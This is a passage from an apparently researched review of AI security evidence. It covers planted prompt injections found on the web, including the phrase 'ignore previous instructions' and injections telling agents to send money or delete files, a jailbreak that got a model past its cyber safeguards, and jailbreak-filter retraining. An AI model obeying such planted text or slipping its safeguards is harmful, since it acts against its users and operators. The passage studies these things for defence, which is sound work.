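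Anthropic stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's encrypted reasoning, because distillers used such edits to make the model print that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that legitimate programs also make these edits, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers now have to rework them or drop the reasoning, which can make later answers considerably longer and more expensive. Xu reports that Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that the company charges for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

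The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would then receive worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably more harmful than a refusal. O'Shei objects to hiding the model's reasoning at all, because people who run agents use it to notice when an agent is going wrong, sometimes before it does something destructive.

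## Observations of deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers, or from people a company or organiser had invited to attack. Real attackers choose their own targets, pay their own costs and rarely disclose what worked. Evidence about them comes mainly from searches of the public web and security companies' records. Tests on products already on sale, and surveys of the people who run models, help show how much laboratory results matter in practice.

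### Instructions planted on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions to AI systems. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Further searches, using two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. About half of all matches were false alarms.

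Of the injections, 78% were in content from the site's operator, 20% were in material that outsiders place on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in visitors' comments and posts. Many operators seem to be protecting themselves. In 4,093 cases, the text was an instruction to AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. In 3,096 cases, it was meant to expose bots, for example through an instruction that any AI filling in a form include a certain word. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data.

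The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them write garbage. Khodayari and colleagues class these injections as offensive, but the main targets are programs that collect data from websites, so a site owner may well regard them as self-defence too.

Of the injections, 95% came from 54 templates. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A filter that recognised these templates would catch nearly all the injections in this collection, although an attacker could evade it by rewording the injection. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Many were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

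Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by choosing 100 different ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
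| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Compliance was highest, at 8.0%, when small models read plain text. The researchers think page structure helps because it reveals that an instruction was hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Some of the apparent protection comes from failures, since HTML code and full responses were often too long for the model to process. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, because they rarely caused failures and still produced much lower compliance than plain text.

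Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates apply to summaries, not to agents that can act. The instructions were also generic, while participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena wrote theirs for a particular agent and task. So a low success rate for copied text on web pages is little reassurance against an attacker who knows which assistant the victim uses.

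### Google's scan and Unit 42's cases

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections and published its results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a page designed to trap AI readers in an endless stream of text. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

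Google reported that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the underlying counts, so the increase might represent a handful of pages or thousands. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers with more serious intentions. In December 2025 it reported a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attacker hid the same message in different ways, including invisible text, several languages and code that assembled it only after the page loaded. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

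Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. Its evidence shows that they are attempting this, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working ad-review system. Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no AI that reads the page has a database to delete. Attackers requested the destruction of data in 14.2% of recorded cases and only irrelevant output in 28.6%, but Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of cases. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks.

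Researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found similar payment instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thinks templates shared across several sites suggest organised tools. The templates could equally come from people copying an example they had read about. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination behind the templates in their data.

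### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections using known phrases, so their sample favors injections that contain those phrases. They report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the AI's task outright, but many of their search phrases were instructions to do that. A planted message that politely asks an assistant to forward an invoice would probably not match any of those phrases. The search also missed most instructions in other languages, in images or in disguised text, so they present their count as a lower bound.

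Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. It also contains no private emails or company documents, which are the more obvious places to attack someone's assistant. A site can also show the planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and send the archive's crawler a harmless page.

Security companies see some of this private traffic, but mainly what passes through their customers' systems and what their detectors recognise. They can usually tell that a page contained an instruction, but not what happened after an agent read it. The web searches don't show what happened either, so they are good evidence that many people are trying prompt injection, but not of how much harm it does.

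### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into employees' computers, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

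Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames the practice of letting AI write software. In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The link to AI is weak, since someone looking for a text editor could have made the same mistake.

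Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new part of the Binance hack was the use of the victim's own AI tool (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and "none of it required a model", he said.

Segal's account fits the known steps better than the headline does, but it doesn't establish how much the tool contributed. If the tool only ran commands that the stolen account could already run, an ordinary remote-control program would have worked as well, and the remedy is to restrict the account. If the attackers got the tool to do something the account's owner could not, the tool gave them extra power. The theft is therefore evidence that attackers will use a company's AI tools once they have broken in, but not that they fooled a model.

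### Attacks on production cars

Researchers can also try published attacks on products that people already use. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to keep the cars from detecting the signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available machine-learning models and hoped that the attacks would also work on the cars.

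Researchers reproduced three published attacks on cars that read traffic signs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. The researchers used two types of sign, though not every car could read both, and tested 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and the model used to design the attack. Two combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, a success rate of 6.67%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and the researchers informed its maker.

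Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is memory. When they showed a sign to a parked car for one second and then hid it for a minute, three of the four models still remembered it until they had driven past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the car has n independent chances, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, then

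chance of hiding a real sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a system has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35% of the time. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so an attack that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall 65% of the time. Researchers had usually averaged results over camera frames or distances, which conceals this difference. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks that had scored about 50% to 90% on the older measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had white-box access.

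Memory of stop signs cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice has it. The cars' recognition models probably also differ too much from the research models for most attacks to transfer.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, which gave the cameras far more time to detect each sign than they would have at normal speed. An attacker could also buy the same model of car and adjust the stickers until they worked. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. The newer result shows that success against one product is weak evidence that an attack will work on others, but it does not show that cars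 in general are safe.

Commercial image-recognition services have also proved harder to attack than research models. Earlier papers had reported black-box attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on cloud services and found them less effective. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measured the attacks' success.

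### Surveys of practitioners

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper. Twenty-five of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would affect them most, the organisations named poisoning more often than any other.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Organisations used more defences if they had been exposed to threats or thought they were likely targets. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it delays protection against attacks that an organisation hasn't noticed yet.

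*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared the six kinds of attack that researchers study most with how companies use models. All six could happen in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they usually would.

The respondents in these surveys were not a random sample of the industry, and people can report only the attacks they know about. The surveys also took place before companies widely let language models send messages or spend money, so the answers may provide little evidence about prompt injection against agents.

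### Whether real attackers use gradients

At a research seminar in July 2022, Grosse presented results from a survey of practitioners, and several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This prompted Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to look for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), they argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against the sophisticated attacks in research papers.

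Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

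In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. However, the winner was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of total effort.

Real systems also contain more than a single model. Facebook's spam detection passes events through several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The result doesn't appear immediately, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change made a difference. Yet of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78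 considered only deep learning, and just three gave any cost in dollars.

Later work mostly supports this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases presented as real-world attacks and points out that academics staged some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about systems that detect network intrusions, still notes a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade one. The Binance thieves also fit the pattern, relying mostly on deception and stolen credentials even though they had billions of dollars to gain and months to prepare.

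But the absence of reports is weak evidence, because an attack that fools a detector may not raise an alarm. If attackers had used gradients 100 times, and each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The phishing data could also miss successful attacks, because the researchers examined pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised page might make the detector confidently wrong and never reach a human reviewer. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

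Black-box attackers can find the same errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the best one at each step. A gradient-based test can therefore reveal a real weakness even if no criminal would use gradients to find it.

Apruzzese and colleagues' strongest argument is economic, and it depends on what attacks currently cost. If attackers choose the cheapest method that works, they have no reason to compute gradients while an old trick gets past the filter. They might gain a reason if defenders block the old tricks or if advanced attacks become cheaper. Google expects prompt injection to become cheaper because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that agents can already break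 some published image defences cheaply. Companies that set their priorities by what attackers do today will need to recheck the costs of attacks as such tools improve.

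## Case reports of failure and recovery

Most of the experiments described so far end when a defence fails. In a real system, the operators then have to notice the failure, limit the harm and restore normal service, which benchmarks rarely measure. Much of the evidence on this comes from reports of single failures. These reports can show in detail how a failure unfolded, but not how often such failures happen, because organisations seldom publish the ones they caught early. They also can't show what would have happened if the operators had responded differently.

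### Monitoring, abstention, fallback and rollback

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its answers with the correct ones, but the correct answers often arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recommend that hospitals also watch for statistical changes in a model's inputs and outputs, and make it easy for doctors and nurses to report doubtful results. Some of the causes of dataset shift they list happen on a known date, such as the introduction of a new scanner or an update to the patient-record software, so a hospital can check the model that day without waiting for errors.

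A model can also abstain, which means leaving an input to a person or another system when it is unsure. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

error rate among answered cases = wrong answers / inputs answered

Suppose a model would misread 80 of 1,000 X-rays, an error rate of 8%. If a radiologist instead reads the 200 on which the model has the lowest confidence, and these include 60 of the errors, the model's coverage is 80% and its error rate on the other 800 is 20/800, or 2.5%.

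Then the hospital buys a new scanner. If the system degrades gracefully, the model becomes unsure more often. It might leave 600 X-rays to the radiologist and keep its 2.5% error rate on the other 400. Patients are as safe as before, but the radiologist has three times as much work. Suppose instead that the model stays confident but would misread 200 of the 1,000 X-rays. If it leaves 200 X-rays to the radiologist, and only 40 of them are ones it would misread, its error rate on the rest is 160/800, or 20%, the same as if it had answered all 1,000. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can help decide when to abstain, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

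A fallback handles the cases that the model does not, or all cases if engineers switch the model off. It may be a fixed rule, an older model, a person, or a safe stop. It needs enough capacity for days when it receives unusually many cases, and it must not depend on whatever made the model fail, such as a dirty camera.

In a rollback, engineers restore an earlier version of the system. This is quick if they have kept that version, and it works well when an update caused the failure. It helps much less when the world has changed, because the earlier version also learned from data that predates the change. Before returning a repaired model to service, engineers can run it for a while and check its answers without showing them to users. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for models that a hospital introduces in a new setting.

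### Retraining filters on new attacks

Developers can defend against jailbreaks by collecting new attacks as they appear and retraining their filters. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples. They compared five methods, all of which start by having a language model write many variations on each observed jailbreak, a step called "proliferation". The best one was to fine-tune a classifier on these variations so that it would block similar prompts.

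With only one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on a second set that differed more from the examples. Better results depended on the quality of the model that wrote variations of the examples and on how many it wrote.

This is encouraging, but the method can't start until the developer has seen an attack, and a careful attacker may use a jailbreak for months without anyone reporting it. The benchmark also used jailbreaks prepared in advance, so it did not measure what attackers could do after studying the updated filter. The Go program KataGo, for example, still lost most games to a retrained attacker after its developer had added the ring attack to its training.

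Retraining can also make a filter too strict, as Zhang and colleagues found when they retrained a detector of malicious web pages. Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5, described below, had a milder version of the same problem.

### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores each patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6.

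In spring 2020, many of the hospital's patients had fevers from COVID-19, so fever became less reliable evidence of bacterial sepsis. The hospital had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Nurses reported far more sepsis alerts than they could handle. In April, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, the hospital's committee on clinical AI switched the alerts off.

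*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts that the model's scores would have produced at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. Each row below covers one week.

| Week begins, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
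| Same day | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the week that began on day 7, the number of alerts was still normal because the hospitals had fewer and fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert had started to rise. If Michigan's figures followed the average, an automatic check on that share, rather than on the number of alerts, could have flagged the change a week or two before the nurses' complaints led to the pause.

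It is less clear whether the model's accuracy had fallen. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and point out that sicker patients could explain the larger share of alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee, is an author of both papers. Even correct alerts can do harm if there are too many for staff to act on, so the committee did not need to settle the question before acting.

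Pausing the alerts probably did little harm. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes a study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, though the researchers defined sepsis differently from the model's developer. Doctors would presumably have noticed some of the other 843 without an alert. But nobody has reported how many patients the alerts would have helped in April 2020, or whether raising the threshold above 6 would have worked better than switching the alerts off.

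Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused it. The papers also give no date for its return to service. The case is good evidence that a hospital can limit a failure within weeks if staff have somewhere to report it, but it doesn't show how to return such a model to service.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but when a car's confidence is low, it sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. In the terms above, the car abstains and the remote worker is the fallback.

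According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a surge of requests for confirmation checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks early on as a precaution. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

Such a system can fail suddenly when requests start arriving faster than remote workers can answer them. If workers can answer ten requests a minute and nine arrive, cars seldom wait long, but if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 12 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, though a fleet needs far fewer operators than cars as long as the cars don't all need help at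 once.

Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to its California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve it after the rest. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

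Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal. At about 5:55 pm it switched to its fallback, suspending rides and telling its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, and that emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline at about 3 pm. Their 31 calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold. One member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine's route to an active fire.

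Some of the differences may be a matter of definition, since Waymo's 5 pm start refers to problems at dark signals and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. The counts of cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves are harder to reconcile. Waymo knew of two, while the city documented at least four. Problems also continued after Waymo suspended rides. Of the 42 incidents reported to the city, more came in between 6 and 8 pm than at any other time. The cars still had to cross dark junctions to get to a depot, and some of Waymo's facilities had lost power.

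The city had six such reports on the previous Saturday, but SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40%, and most were unrelated to Waymo. The city could not check how long the stops lasted or where they happened because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential.

Stopping when unsure is a sensible rule for one car but works poorly when hundreds of cars are in the same blackout. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies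 use remote assistance.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The second change lets cars handle more signals on their own but may lead to more errors, since a car that asks less often will sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issues for new rules to address. The city wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and to test them in joint exercises. It also notes that dispatchers had already failed to get an effective response from the hotline in June 2025. A state law now requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

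Later events give mixed evidence on whether the changes worked. In July 2026 the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, St. Clair reported that the company would stop service before heavy rain and unusually high tides (*SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Passengers lose their rides either way, but stopping early lets the company park its cars while the streets are still passable. Nobody knows how much an earlier suspension would have helped in December.

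### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

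In this case, outsiders found a weakness and the US government learned of it, though neither the model nor its users had changed. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Customers had to switch to other models.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Those 19 days are a poor measure of how fast engineers can repair a filter, because the return date also depended on the government.

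Since the repair, the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic does not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not the variations an attacker might try next.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concludes that the technique got past the filter only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution.

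If the tests are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass. But the tests only cover what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have used the same technique to find flaws that weaker models would miss. Describing the bypass as a breach of the margin is also debatable, because Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses, published after the relaunch, places exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The safeguard therefore seems to have failed at part of what it was meant to do, even if the failure did little to help anyone.

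Independent views are scarce. The security expert Bruce Schneier was dismissive of the safeguards, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he did not assess how much an attacker could gain. Commenters on his post took him to mean a separate jailbreak by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. One thought that jailbreak mattered little because most users could not repeat it.

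Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this assessment without independently confirming it. FAR.AI provided better evidence in mid-July, when it tested Fable 5 in five domains, including cyberattacks, and found no universal jailbreak in any of them. But those tests came after the repair, so they are weak evidence about the June version. None of this evidence shows whether leaving the model online for those 19 days would have led to an attack.

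### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for jailbreaks that concern cybersecurity. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
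| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted person found it and keeps it secret | It is already public |

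The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level given by the total but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, or if developers have no quick fix.

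A jailbreak's score on the scale can rise or fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would score high. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero. Discoverability can change even faster, because a secret technique becomes public as soon as somebody posts it.

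The Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0 based on Anthropic's own tests, in which weaker models could do the same work. Someone who doubted those tests could rate it higher, and the draft scale cannot settle that disagreement. The scale does show that both sides would need a comparison, preferably by an outside body, of what attackers can do with the jailbroken model and what they can do with the tools they already have.
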